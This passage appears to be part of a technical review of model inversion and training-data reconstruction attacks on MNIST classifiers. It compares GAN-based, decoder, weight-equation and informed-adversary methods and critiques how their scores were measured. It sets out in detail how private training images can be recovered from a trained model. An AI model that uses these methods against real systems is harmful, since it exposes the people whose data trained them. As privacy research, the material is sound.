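Zhang and colleagues split MNIST by digit. Their target classifier had three convolutional and two pooling layers and covered only the digits 5 to 9, for which they had 34,265 images. They trained the GAN on about 36,000 images of the digits 0 to 4, plus extra images they made by interpolating between the codes of an autoencoder trained on those digits.

| | Simple inversion | GMI |
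|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Distance to the nearest training image of the class | 31.60 | 4.04 |
| Distance to the centre of the class | 82.69 | 16.17 |

A score of 40% can overstate how often the attack works, because the evaluation classifier assigns a digit to every image, even noise. If the classifier has five outputs, random guessing scores 20%. Labelling every image "8" also scores 20%, since one request in five is for an 8. With ten outputs, random guessing scores 10%. Zhang and colleagues describe the classifier's layers but not how many digits it covered in this test.

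The percentages may also come from very few images. GMI keeps one result per class, and 40% and 80% match two and four digits out of five. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on a classifier of seven chest diseases and got 14% and 71%, which match one and five out of seven. If each score does come from one image per class, simple inversion got two digits right. Random guessing, with a 20% chance on each digit, would get at least two right about a quarter of the time. It would get four or more right less than 1% of the time, so GMI's score is hard to explain by chance. The gap between the methods is less certain. If they were equally good and got six digits right between them, GMI would get at least four of the six about a quarter of the time.

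The distances are better evidence that simple inversion failed, because noise that the evaluation classifier happens to label "7" can still have features unlike those of any real 7. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between features in that classifier's penultimate layer, and simple inversion's images were nearly eight times as far from the nearest training image as GMI's. However, it's hard to tell whether GMI's distance of 4.04 is close without knowing the usual distance between two real 7s.

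### When a 6 passes for a 0

In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues swapped the two halves of MNIST, training the target classifier on digits 0 to 4 and the GAN on 5 to 9. The evaluation classifier covered all ten digits. With this split, GMI's attack accuracy was 8%.

GMI's images showed digits rather than noise. When the attacker asked for a 0, GMI tended to produce a 6, the most similar digit in its public data. Chen, Jia and Qi (2020) mention 7s in place of 1s in *Improved Techniques for Model Inversion Attack*, an earlier version of the same work.

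The target classifier accepted these digits because it had no output for them. Suppose a picture of a 6 gets a score of 4 for "0" and −1 for each of "1" to "4". The softmax then gives "0" a probability of

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 4e^{-1}} \approx 0.97.$$

If the classifier also had an output for "6", with a score of 9, the probability of "0" would fall below 1%. An attack on the five-digit classifier can therefore succeed by its own measure while producing a well-formed picture of the wrong digit.

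The opposite mistake could have raised the original 80%. If Zhang and colleagues' evaluation classifier covered only 5 to 9, a generated 0 would probably count as a successful 6. That would explain some of the drop to 8%. The scoring also differed, because Zhang and colleagues kept the result with the lowest identity loss out of five attempts, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged the accuracy over all five. Some digits may also be easier than others to build from the other half of the digits. On faces, where neither the missing outputs nor the choice of digits matters, GMI's accuracy against the same type of network (face.evoLVe) was 46% in Zhang and colleagues' work and 31% in Chen and colleagues'.

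### Getting more from the same public images

Chen and colleagues' attack, KED-MI, scored 68% on the same test. It uses the same public digits as GMI but also uses the target classifier when training the GAN.

The attacker runs every public image through the target classifier and keeps the probabilities as a label. A public 6 might be labelled 97% "0", for example. The discriminator learns both to predict these labels and to tell real images from generated ones. The generator learns to produce images whose average features, as computed by the discriminator, match those of public images. An extra loss term favours images that the discriminator confidently assigns to one class. This training should encourage the generator to keep the details that affect the target classifier's output.

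In the search stage, GMI adjusts a single latent vector, while KED-MI adjusts the mean and spread of a normal distribution over latent vectors. The attacker can then draw several reconstructions from that distribution.

KED-MI produced recognisable 0s even though its public data contained none. Perhaps it learned to vary the loop and the tail of a 6 separately, since the loop makes the target classifier predict "0", but Chen and colleagues did not test this. They measured the effect of each change only on faces, where the new labels raised attack accuracy from 21% to 35%, adding the confidence term raised it to 43%, and adding the distribution over latent vectors raised it to 72%.

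The exact MNIST scores are not very reliable. The 2020 version gives 0% for GMI and 56% for KED-MI, and the later version gives 8% and 68%, but the nearest-neighbour distances are identical in both. The later version doesn't explain the change. KED-MI scores far higher than GMI in both versions.

### Letters as public data

In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained the generator on handwritten letters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. They attacked a ResNet10, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, that classified all ten digits with 98.1% validation accuracy. In this setup, their own implementation of GMI reached 92%.

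Their new attack, variational model inversion (VMI), looks for a whole distribution $q$ of latent vectors that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[-\log P_c(G(z))] + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_z).$$

The first term is the average identity loss. The second measures how far $q$ is from $p_z$, the distribution of latent vectors used to train the GAN. If $\gamma$ is zero, the best solution puts all the probability on a single latent vector. A larger $\gamma$ gives more varied images but usually lower accuracy. On MNIST, VMI scored 93% when $q$ was a normal distribution and 95% when $q$ could take more complicated shapes. With letters as public data, VMI's more elaborate search improved on GMI by at most three percentage points.

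Simple inversion scored 0% on the evaluation classifier, which had the same architecture and training settings as the target and differed only in its random seed. Noise that worked on the target therefore failed even on a very similar network. However, this similarity could make the generative attacks look better than they are, because the two networks probably share some weaknesses.

The high accuracies also don't mean that the images looked like real MNIST digits, since an image can be recognisable as a 3 without passing for a real MNIST 3. Using features from a standard image-recognition network, Wang, Fu and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones. It was 25% for GMI and at most 35% for VMI, though those features may suit digits poorly and the scores varied a lot between digits.

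### Changing the search or the number of classifiers

In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues kept the generators from GMI, KED-MI and VMI and changed the search method. They repeated the earlier papers' MNIST set-ups, with digits or letters as public data, but the main paper gives scores only for faces.

One change was to raise the target's raw class score instead of its probability, with a penalty that keeps the internal features within a normal range. The other was to train several copies of the target to imitate its outputs on public images, then attack the copies along with the original. The copies help to rule out images that score well only because of one network's quirks. Of KED-MI's faces, 26.7% had a low identity loss on the target but a high one on a second classifier.

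Together, the changes raised GMI's accuracy on one face classifier from 30.6% to 82.4%, slightly above the 80.5% that KED-MI's specially trained generator reached with the old search. A low score for a generative attack therefore doesn't prove that its generator can't produce the necessary images, since the search may be failing to find them.

The raw score might also help with the 6 that is classified as a 0. The probability of "0" is already near its maximum for such a 6, so continuing the search can barely raise it. The raw score has no such limit and could keep rising as the digit gets rounder, if the generator can produce a rounder digit.

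In *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, Wang and Kurz (2021) attacked up to eight MNIST classifiers at once. Their generator takes a requested digit and a random vector, and it trains directly against the frozen classifiers, with no separate search. One version adds a discriminator that pushes the generated images to look like EMNIST letters, while the other trains without a discriminator or any image data.

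### Reading the scores together

The table gives attack accuracy for attacks on a single MNIST classifier.

| Attack and source | Public data | Target classifier | Attack accuracy | Evaluation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple inversion, Zhang and colleagues | none | 3 convolutional layers, digits 5–9 | 40% | 5 convolutional layers, number of digits not given |
| GMI, Zhang and colleagues | digits 0–4 | same | 80% | same |
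| GMI, Chen and colleagues | digits 5–9 | 3 convolutional layers, digits 0–4 | 8% | 5 convolutional layers, all ten digits |
| KED-MI, Chen and colleagues | digits 5–9 | same | 68% | same |
| Simple inversion, Wang, Fu and colleagues | none | ResNet10, all ten digits | 0% | same design as the target |
| GMI, Wang, Fu and colleagues | letters | same | 92% | same |
| VMI, Wang, Fu and colleagues | letters | same | 93–95% | same |
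| Trained generator, Wang and Kurz | none | LeNet-5, all ten digits | 21–62% | ResNet-18, trained on the MNIST test set |
| Trained generator, Wang and Kurz | letters | same | 79–85% | same |

Only rows from the same paper can be compared fairly. VMI's 95% doesn't show that it is better than KED-MI, because KED-MI's generator was trained on other digits, while VMI's was trained on letters, which can make the task easier. A handwritten O is almost a 0, and I, Z, S and B are close to 1, 2, 5 and 8. Distances are even less comparable across papers, since each evaluation classifier has its own scale. For example, GMI's nearest-neighbour distance was 4.04 in Zhang and colleagues' test and 126.61 in Chen and colleagues' test.

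### The generator without the classifier

The results on faces show most clearly that the target classifier matters. Zhang and colleagues attacked three face classifiers covering 1,000 people, using only a label. GMI scored 28%, 44% and 46%, while the generator alone scored 0%.

Matching one person in a thousand is a strict test, so a generator could get some features right and still score zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked broader attributes. The generator alone matched the target's gender 51% of the time, which is about chance, and GMI matched it 74% of the time. For glasses, the generator alone scored 78% and GMI scored 90%, so only the extra 12 percentage points are evidence of a leak from the classifier.

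Zhang and colleagues left out the generator-only control on MNIST because its results were close to random guessing. If the images don't depend on the requested digit and the attacker requests each of the ten digits equally often, the expected accuracy is exactly 10%, however realistic the generator's digits are. GMI's 92% accuracy with letters must therefore depend on the classifier.

But the classifier may have contributed very little of the shape. If a generator can already draw all ten digits, the classifier only has to determine which one it draws, which takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information if all ten are equally likely. The thickness, slant and curves of the strokes can all come from the public data. A generator trained on letters can't already draw every digit, but it comes much closer than one that has to turn a 6 into a 0. For this reason, KED-MI's 68% is in one way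 more impressive than the 92%.

### Less public data, or a different kind

Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in GMI's public data by a factor of ten, and accuracy barely changed. That result probably doesn't apply to an attacker who has only a label, because the attacker in this test very likely also had a photograph of the target with the middle of the face covered. The scores were 70–81%, far above the 28–46% for attacks from a label alone, and the simple-inversion scores beside them are the same as in an experiment where the attacker had such photographs. In that experiment, a generator without the classifier already identified 34% of the people, because the uncovered parts of the photographs revealed so much.

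Changing the kind of image had a larger effect in attacks that used only a label. Chen and colleagues used three sources of public photographs to attack a classifier of celebrity faces.

| Public photographs | GMI | KED-MI |
|---|---|---|
| Other people from the same collection | 21% | 72% |
| Flickr-Faces-HQ, with more varied ages and backgrounds | 15% | 36% |
| FaceScrub, with some dark or partly visible faces | 3% | 13% |

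KED-MI's accuracy fell by half with the Flickr photographs and by more than four fifths with FaceScrub. All three collections contain faces, so the public images also have to match the private ones in lighting, framing and quality.

None of these papers reports the equivalent test on digits, with one target classifier and several sources of public images. GMI's two experiments, which scored 8% and 92%, come close, but they differ in both the public images and the classifier. Letters include an O that can serve as a 0, and the classifier in the letter experiment had an output for "6", so a generated 6 would not have passed as a 0. Training the generator on 5 to 9 and attacking a ten-digit classifier would separate the effects of these two differences.

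### A generator that never sees a real image

Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, tested a generator with no public data at all. Their attacker has only black-box access, so they also train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the target and supplies the gradients. To reconstruct a 3, the attack repeats these steps:

1. The generator turns random vectors into 64 images, and the attacker prepares another 64 images of pure noise.
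2. The attacker sends all 128 images to the target classifier and records the probabilities.
3. The surrogate trains on the images and the target's answers.
4. The attacker freezes the surrogate and trains the generator until the surrogate labels its images "3".

The surrogate's loss is

$$L_S = L(\text{noise}) - k\,L(\text{generated}),$$

where each $L$ measures the disagreement with the target's answers. The minus sign rewards the surrogate for disagreeing with the target on generated images, which sets up a contest like the one in a GAN. The weight $k$ starts at only 0.001 and adjusts automatically to keep the two networks in balance.

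An attack on one digit took about 320,000 queries on average, or roughly six hours at 70 milliseconds per query. The raw images were noisy, so Aïvodji and colleagues developed a way to combine 1,000 of them into one. They removed fine detail that most of the images didn't share, blurred the results, picked out the edges and took the median of each pixel.

They then showed reconstructions to 13 people and asked which digit each one represented. "Unable to decide" counted as a wrong answer.

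| Target classifier | Test accuracy | Surrogate's fidelity to the target | Images the surrogate gave the requested label | Correct answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 83% | 0.91 | 98% | 55% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 91% | 0.73 | 100% | 49% |
| Perceptron, two hidden layers | 94% | 0.71 | 100% | 28% |
| One convolutional layer | 99% | 0.83 | 74% | 27% |
| Two convolutional layers | 99% | 0.56 | 100% | 21% |

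More than half of the participants recognised six of the ten digits reconstructed from softmax regression, but only one of those from the deeper convolutional network. For the deeper network, about 27 of 130 answers were correct (21%), compared with the 13 expected from random guessing. Yet the surrogate gave every generated image the requested label. Without real images, the generator produced the same kind of noise as simple inversion.

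Some digits were much easier to recognise than others. For the perceptron with one hidden layer, all 13 people recognised the 3 and 12 recognised the 2, but only two recognised the 1 and one recognised the 9. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that digits with more distinctive features are easier to reconstruct.

The missing images may not be the only reason for the poor results on convolutional networks. Fidelity is the average agreement between surrogate and target on random noise, where 1 is a perfect match. The deeper network's surrogate had a fidelity of only 0.56, so the generator was learning from a bad copy. Low fidelity can't explain all the poor results, though, because the surrogate for the network with one convolutional layer had a fidelity of 0.83, better than for either perceptron, and people still recognised only 27% of its digits.

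The 55% for softmax regression is weak evidence that generators help, because simple inversion already works on that kind of classifier. The results for convolutional networks are more relevant because simple inversion fails on them, and a generator without image knowledge helped very little there.

### Images or architecture?

A convolutional generator's architecture might make it favour smooth, connected strokes even before it has seen any images. Wang and Kurz provide the best test of this, because they trained their generator with and without letters against the same classifiers. For this comparison, they trained each classifier on a different quarter of the MNIST training set and judged 10,000 generated digits per attack.

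They also tried two additions to the basic loss. One rewards confident predictions, and the other raises the classifier's highest raw score.

| Classifiers attacked | Loss | No images | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic | 21% | 80% |
| 1 | with confidence term | 22% | 79% |
| 1 | with confidence and raw-score terms | 62% | 85% |
| 2 | basic | 52% | 80% |
| 2 | with both terms | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | basic | 80% | 83% |
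| 4 | with both terms | 90% | 90% |

With one classifier and the basic loss, the generator's architecture alone helped little. Without training on images, the generator scored 21%, where chance is 10%. Training it on images of letters added 59 percentage points, more than four fifths of the total improvement over chance.

Letters account for a much smaller share of the improvement over chance with the better loss. The generator reached 62% without images, and letters added 23 points, just under a third of the total improvement. Almost all of the rise from 21% to 62% came with the raw-score term, since the confidence term alone had added only one point. So part of the apparent need for public images comes from a weakness of the usual loss.

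Additional classifiers can also replace public images. With two classifiers and both extra terms, adding public images of letters made no difference to attack accuracy. Noise that exploits the quirks of one network is less likely to work on another, which pushes the generator towards features that both networks use. Wang and Kurz found that pairs of classifiers with more dissimilar outputs gave better reconstructions, which supports this explanation. However, two classifiers trained on separate quarters of MNIST have seen twice as many digits as one, so the extra training data may also help the attacker.

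The generators trained without images produced recognisable patterns, but those trained with letters still produced more realistic digits. Attack accuracy doesn't measure this difference in appearance.

For an attacker with one convolutional classifier and an ordinary loss, most of the gain on digits comes from knowing what handwriting looks like. It is still unclear how much the generator's architecture adds under the better loss, which includes the raw-score term. The generator reached 62% without using any images, but Wang and Kurz did not run simple inversion on the same LeNet-5 with that loss. If simple inversion also reached about 60%, the architecture would have contributed almost nothing beyond the effect of the loss.

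## Can training digits be recovered without a GAN?

Researchers have recovered individual MNIST training images without a GAN, but only when the classifier was trained on a few hundred digits or the attacker already knew almost the whole training set. Unlike pixel-space inversion, those attacks treat the classifier's weights as a record of its training. Hand-made penalties and decoder networks are simpler alternatives, but they only supply the prior over images that pixel-space inversion lacks.

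### Hand-made priors

A hand-made prior is a formula that penalises unrealistic images. The attacker adds it to the cost function, where MI-Face has its auxiliary term. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) describes several. The simplest raises every pixel value to a power and adds up the results, which stops individual pixels from growing very large. Simonyan and colleagues used squares, and later work on photographs used sixth powers.

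Total variation instead penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In one common version the penalty is

$$V(x) = \sum_{p \sim q} (x_p - x_q)^2,$$

where the sum covers every pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ that touch side by side or one above the other.

Suppose 100 pixels in the middle of a black MNIST frame are white. If they are scattered with no two adjacent, each differs by 1 from its four neighbours, and the total variation penalty is 400. If they form a stroke 20 pixels tall and 5 wide, only pixels along the outline differ from their neighbours, and the penalty is 50. Total variation therefore discourages speckle, but it contains no information about digits. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels has a lower penalty than the stroke, at 40, and a blank frame has a penalty of 0.

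Attackers can also blur the image during the search or shift it randomly before each step. Yang and colleagues consider all such priors too limited to capture what training images look like, especially when the target is a large network. Most of the evidence for these priors comes from photographs, so it is hard to judge how much they would improve a reconstructed digit.

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes its penalty from the classifier itself. It needs a network with batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales internal features and stores a running mean and variance for each one during training. The attacker optimises a whole batch of images at once and adds the penalty

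$$R = \sum_l \Bigl( \lVert \mu_l - \hat\mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma^2_l - \hat\sigma^2_l \rVert \Bigr),$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the means and variances of the batch's features at layer $l$, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma^2_l$ are the stored values. Noise that gets the label "3" may produce far more activity in the early layers than real digits do, and the penalty would then count against it.

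DeepInversion's prior comes from batch normalisation statistics, which the classifier stores while training on the private data, so the attacker needs no public images. On MNIST, these statistics mix all ten digits, so a batch of perfect 3s would not match them exactly. Reconstructing all ten classes in one batch should work better. LeNet-5 is older than batch normalisation and has no such statistics to match. DeepInversion is best known for its results on photographs, which are a poor guide to its performance on digits.

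### A network that runs the classifier backwards

Yang and colleagues replace the search with a decoder, a second network that takes the classifier's output and returns an image. The attacker needs only black-box access and a set of public images:

1. Send each public image $a$ to the target classifier and record the vector of probabilities $F(a)$.
2. Keep the $m$ largest probabilities and set the others to zero.
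3. Train the decoder $G$ to turn the shortened vector back into the image $a$.
4. Feed the decoder an output that the classifier gave for someone else's image.

The training objective is the average squared error,

$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_a \bigl\lVert G(\mathrm{trunc}_m(F(a))) - a \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The truncation in step 2 prepares the decoder for services that publish only their top few classes, since a decoder trained only on complete vectors does badly on truncated ones. With $m = 2$, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

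Yang and colleagues also found that raw probabilities make poor inputs, so they take logarithms. The values 0.001 and 0.00001 differ by less than 0.001, but their natural logarithms differ by about 4.6, which is much easier for the decoder to use.

The decoder minimises its squared error by returning the average of all the public images that lead to the same vector. If the vector contains only the label "3", this is the average of every public image classified as a 3. If the vector also contains a small probability for "8", the average covers fewer images, which look more alike.

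The MNIST results fit this account. Yang and colleagues used a convolutional classifier with 99.6% test accuracy and tried three sources of public images for training the decoder. Other MNIST images gave the best reconstructions, and CIFAR-10 photographs gave poor ones. Results fell in between when they trained the classifier on five of the digits and the decoder on the other five. The decoder reconstructed 5, 6, 7 and 9 fairly accurately even though it had never seen them. In separate tests with vectors of 3, 5 and 10 values, the shorter vectors gave more generic digits. The evidence for these results is a set of randomly chosen pictures.

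The decoder recovers an input from the classifier's output for it. It worked on test images as well as training images, so the attack doesn't depend on the classifier having memorised anything. An attacker who has no output from a real image can still give the decoder a made-up vector, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, but gets only a class representative. Yang and colleagues tried this on faces and got recognisable people, unlike with pixel-space inversion.

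A malicious developer can reconstruct digits more accurately from the classifier's ten outputs by training the classifier and decoder together. On MNIST, joint training cut the average reconstruction loss from 0.3120 to 0.0197, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%. The scale of the loss is unclear, so the sixteenfold drop is more informative than either value. An ordinary classifier's ten outputs evidently omit much of the detail they could carry.

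### Equations on the weights

Haim and colleagues start from the weights $\theta$ of a trained classifier and ask which training images could have produced them. Their classifier has a single output $\Phi(\theta; x)$, which is positive for one class ($y = 1$) and negative for the other ($y = -1$).

Each step of training adds a multiple of every image's gradient to the weights. With the usual logistic loss, the multiple shrinks rapidly once the classifier is confident about an image. After long training, nearly all of the change therefore comes from the images closest to the boundary between the classes, and the weights keep growing in an almost fixed direction. In the limit, that direction satisfies

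$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is nonzero only for images on the margin, meaning those tied for closest to the boundary. The underlying theorem assumes that training takes infinitely small steps and that the network at some point classifies every training image correctly. It also requires a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Perceptrons and convolutional networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) meet this requirement if they have no shortcut connections and no added constants (biases) after the first layer.

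The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for images and coefficients that satisfy the equation. The reconstruction loss is

$$L = \Bigl\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Bigr\rVert^2 + a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(-\lambda_i, 0) + b\,R(x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

The second term discourages negative coefficients, and $R$ penalises pixel values outside the permitted range. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strength of these penalties. The attacker doesn't know how many training images there were, so $m$ should be at least twice the largest plausible number, with half of the candidates given each label.

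For MNIST, Haim and colleagues trained their perceptron to tell odd digits from even ones, using 500 images and a million passes through the data. It correctly classified every training digit and 88.0% of the test digits. The network has about 1.79 million weights, and each weight supplies one equation. The 500 images and their coefficients contain 392,500 unknowns, so there are more than four equations for each unknown. All 60,000 training images would bring about 47 million unknowns, and the same network would supply far too few equations.

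The search ran 100 times with 1,000 candidates each time. The 45 best reconstructions closely resemble specific training digits, with some added noise. The paper puts the total number of such reconstructions in the dozens but doesn't give an exact count. By comparison, no more than three or four of the network's 1,000 first-layer weight patterns looked like training images.

Haim and colleagues found the successful reconstructions among 100,000 candidates by comparing them with the real training set, then averaged the closest matches for each image. An attacker doesn't have that set, so the displayed digits are cleaner and easier to find than they would be in a real attack.

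The method also depended heavily on how the classifier was trained. It worked best when the first layer started with unusually small weights, and reconstruction became harder as the training set grew. Haim and colleagues could not get it to work on convolutional networks, although the theorem covers them.

### More classes and other networks

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack to classifiers with many classes. They replaced $y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ with the lead of the correct class over its closest rival,

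$$\Phi_{y_i}(\theta; x_i) - \max_{j \neq y_i} \Phi_j(\theta; x_i).$$

A more direct extension, with a separate coefficient for every wrong class, had failed. The new version has only one coefficient per image, which makes the search much simpler.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 and counted a reconstruction as good if its structural similarity to a training image was above 0.4 (1 means identical). With 500 training images, a ten-class perceptron gave 101 good reconstructions and a two-class one gave 40, probably because more classes put more images on a margin. If the same is true of digits, an ordinary ten-digit classifier would leak more training images than a classifier that separates odd from even.

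Buzaglo and colleagues also removed the need for tiny starting weights by using weight decay, a common training penalty of $\tfrac{w}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights. When training settles, the total gradient is zero, which gives

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell'_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of image $i$'s loss with respect to the output. This has the same form as the earlier equation but doesn't require the weights to approach a limit that they might reach only after extremely long training. With weight decay, the attack recovered images from a small network with one convolutional layer. It also recovered some from a perceptron trained on 5,000 images, though the quality was lower. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the multi-class loss to classifiers that build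 on a network already trained on other data.

### Do the equations have only one solution?

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a two-layer linear network. An attacker can learn only the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$ from its weights. For two-pixel images with the same label, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a coefficient $\lambda_i$ of 1, gives the same sum as the single image (0.5, 0.5) with a coefficient of 2. No attacker could tell these training sets apart, however many weights the network has.

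Squaring the hidden values isn't enough either, but Shen and colleagues prove that cubes or higher powers almost always determine the images on the margin. For cubes, their condition requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ hidden units for images of $d$ pixels, or 307,720 for MNIST, although they describe the required width as moderate. The proof also assumes that the images are linearly independent, so it covers at most 784 of them. It doesn't explain why the attack works on a ReLU network with 1,000 units per layer.

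In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about two-layer ReLU networks. They replace one training image with two copies altered in opposite directions and split its coefficient between them. If both copies activate the same hidden units as the original, the equation still holds. When the training images don't span the whole pixel space, the altered images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. Any set of 500 MNIST digits meets this condition, since 500 images span at most 500 of the 784 dimensions.

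For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, training gives it no weight beyond what remains of its starting value. One copy of a digit can then have a corner value of +1,000 and the other −1,000 without affecting the hidden units. Haim and colleagues ruled out such extremes by limiting pixel values, and they also started their candidates at a suitable scale, which amounts to a weak prior.

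Refael and colleagues tested how much this prior matters on 500 artificial points, all at distance 1 from the origin. The reconstructions got worse the further from that distance the search began, although the final losses were almost the same. They then shifted every pixel in a CIFAR-10 training set by an amount the attacker did not know. The reconstructions showed only vague traces of a few images after a shift of 0.5, and nothing recognisable after a shift of 5.

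They also argue that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, because a better solution of the equation allows the false images to lie further away. But Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both can be right, because a search from a sensible starting point may not find the false solutions that the proof shows to exist.

The search can also drift away from the real images. When Shen and colleagues ran the original attack on a classifier trained on 500 images, the reconstruction loss kept falling while the images first improved and then got worse. Their remedy is to split a stalled candidate into two slightly different copies, each with half the coefficient, and continue the search. They tested splitting on an MNIST classifier trained on 100 digits, using a related method by Loo and colleagues that also uses the network's starting weights.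 Among 25 of the better reconstructions, 21 moved closer to the real digit, but the researchers had picked those 25 partly for their quality after splitting. Most of the full set also improved.

Knowing the starting weights also makes stronger guarantees possible. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network whose first layer stays random and is known to the attacker. They prove that if the network is wide enough, the best solution of the equations very probably contains an approximation of every training image. The network can be narrower if the images lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which helps with digits because their borders are blank. But the required width grows at least with the fourth power of the number of images, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover networks of ordinary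 size.

### An attacker who knows every image but one

The equations are much easier to solve if only one training image is unknown. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the finished model, the training procedure and all of the training set except for one image.

For logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax regression, this attacker can calculate the missing image exactly. At the end of training, the gradients of all the images add up to zero, so the missing image's gradient is minus the sum of the known ones. That gradient is $(P - t)\,x$ for the pixel weights and $P - t$ for the constant, where $P$ is the predicted probability and $t$ is the label. Dividing the pixel gradient by the constant's gradient gives $x$. For example, if the missing gradient is (0.2, 0.1) for two pixels and 0.25 for the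 constant, the image is (0.8, 0.4). The calculation works just as well on a model that hasn't overfitted.

A neural network has no such formula, so Balle and colleagues learn the relationship from examples:

1. Take another digit, add it to the known training images, and train a classifier on them.
2. Repeat this with thousands of different digits, always from the same starting weights.
3. Train a reconstructor network that takes a classifier's weights and returns the added digit.
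4. Feed it the weights of the target classifier.

On MNIST, the known set had 10,000 digits, and the target was a perceptron with ten hidden units and 7,960 weights. Across 1,000 targets, the reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.0089 per pixel. As a baseline, Balle and colleagues used the attacker's own image closest to the missing digit, which had an average error of 0.0232. The attack therefore recovered information about the missing digit that the attacker's own images did not contain. About 8,000 extra classifiers were enough to beat the baseline.

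| Change to the MNIST attack | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0089 |
| Only 1,000 known training images | 0.0094 |
| Raw class scores instead of weights | 0.0110 |
| Only the second layer's weights | 0.0124 |
| ReLU units in the target classifier | 0.0182 |
| Unknown starting weights | 0.0695 |

The attack fails without the starting weights, and training five million extra classifiers from varied starting points didn't help. The random differences between starting points probably hide the small effect of a single digit. An attacker might know the weights if the owner published the training code with a fixed random seed or started from a public model. It is much less realistic for an attacker to know all the other training images, but Balle and colleagues assumed this because a defence that stops such an attacker will also stop weaker ones.

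### One score or the whole classifier

With white-box access, pixel-space inversion uses the weights only to compute how one class score changes with the pixels. Very different sets of handwritten 3s could produce classifiers that give the same image a high score, so the score doesn't identify the 3s in the training set. The attacks by Haim and colleagues and by Balle and colleagues instead look for training images that would account for all the weights.

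| Attack on MNIST | Information from the classifier | Other knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space inversion | one class score and its gradient | none | noise or a class representative |
| Decoder, Yang and colleagues | up to ten probabilities for one image | public images | the input behind that output |
| Weight equations, Haim and colleagues | about 1.79 million weights | pixel range, rough size of the training set | some of the training images |
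| Reconstructor, Balle and colleagues | 7,960 weights | all other training images, starting weights, thousands of extra digits | the missing training image |

The last attack also works without white-box access. In their black-box version, Balle and colleagues ran 200 images through the classifier and used the resulting 2,000 raw scores. The error rose only from 0.0089 to 0.0110. Adding one training digit slightly changes the classifier's scores on many other images, and an attacker who knows the rest of the training set can work backwards from those changes.

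## Do the reconstructions show real training images?

A generated 3 that resembles a training digit is weak evidence of a leak, because almost any good 3 closely resembles one of the roughly 6,000 3s in the training set. Someone who has never seen MNIST could draw a 3 without using the classifier, shrink it to 28 by 28 pixels, and probably find a close match among them.

Melis and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for calling something a privacy violation. They argue that one must show the attacker learned more about the training images than about other members of the same class. Any useful digit classifier reveals something about what a 3 looks like, and that information applies equally well to 3s outside the training set.

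### Class representatives and the people they represent

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues objected that model inversion works the same way whether or not a record was in the training set. Their main example is the warfarin study. The link between genes and dose holds for all patients, so a patient who refused to take part would be almost as exposed as one who joined. The attack works slightly better on patients in the training set, but only someone who already knew who those patients were could measure the difference.

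They also discuss MNIST in connection with kernel logistic regression, a type of classifier that keeps some training images among its parameters. Earlier researchers had extracted such images and printed them beside the originals. Shokri and colleagues replied that any extracted digit must resemble all the images in its class, whether or not they were in the training set. The model did contain training images, so the leak was real, but the resemblance between the printed digits couldn't demonstrate it.

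Melis and colleagues make the same point about GANs. A generated 9 looks like any 9, including the training ones. When they ran the GAN attack on a classifier that sorts faces by gender, it produced a generic woman's face for the class "female", which didn't reveal whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the training set. They found no evidence that the attack can distinguish a training image from a random member of its class. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) allows one exception, extreme overfitting in which the training images are the entire class.

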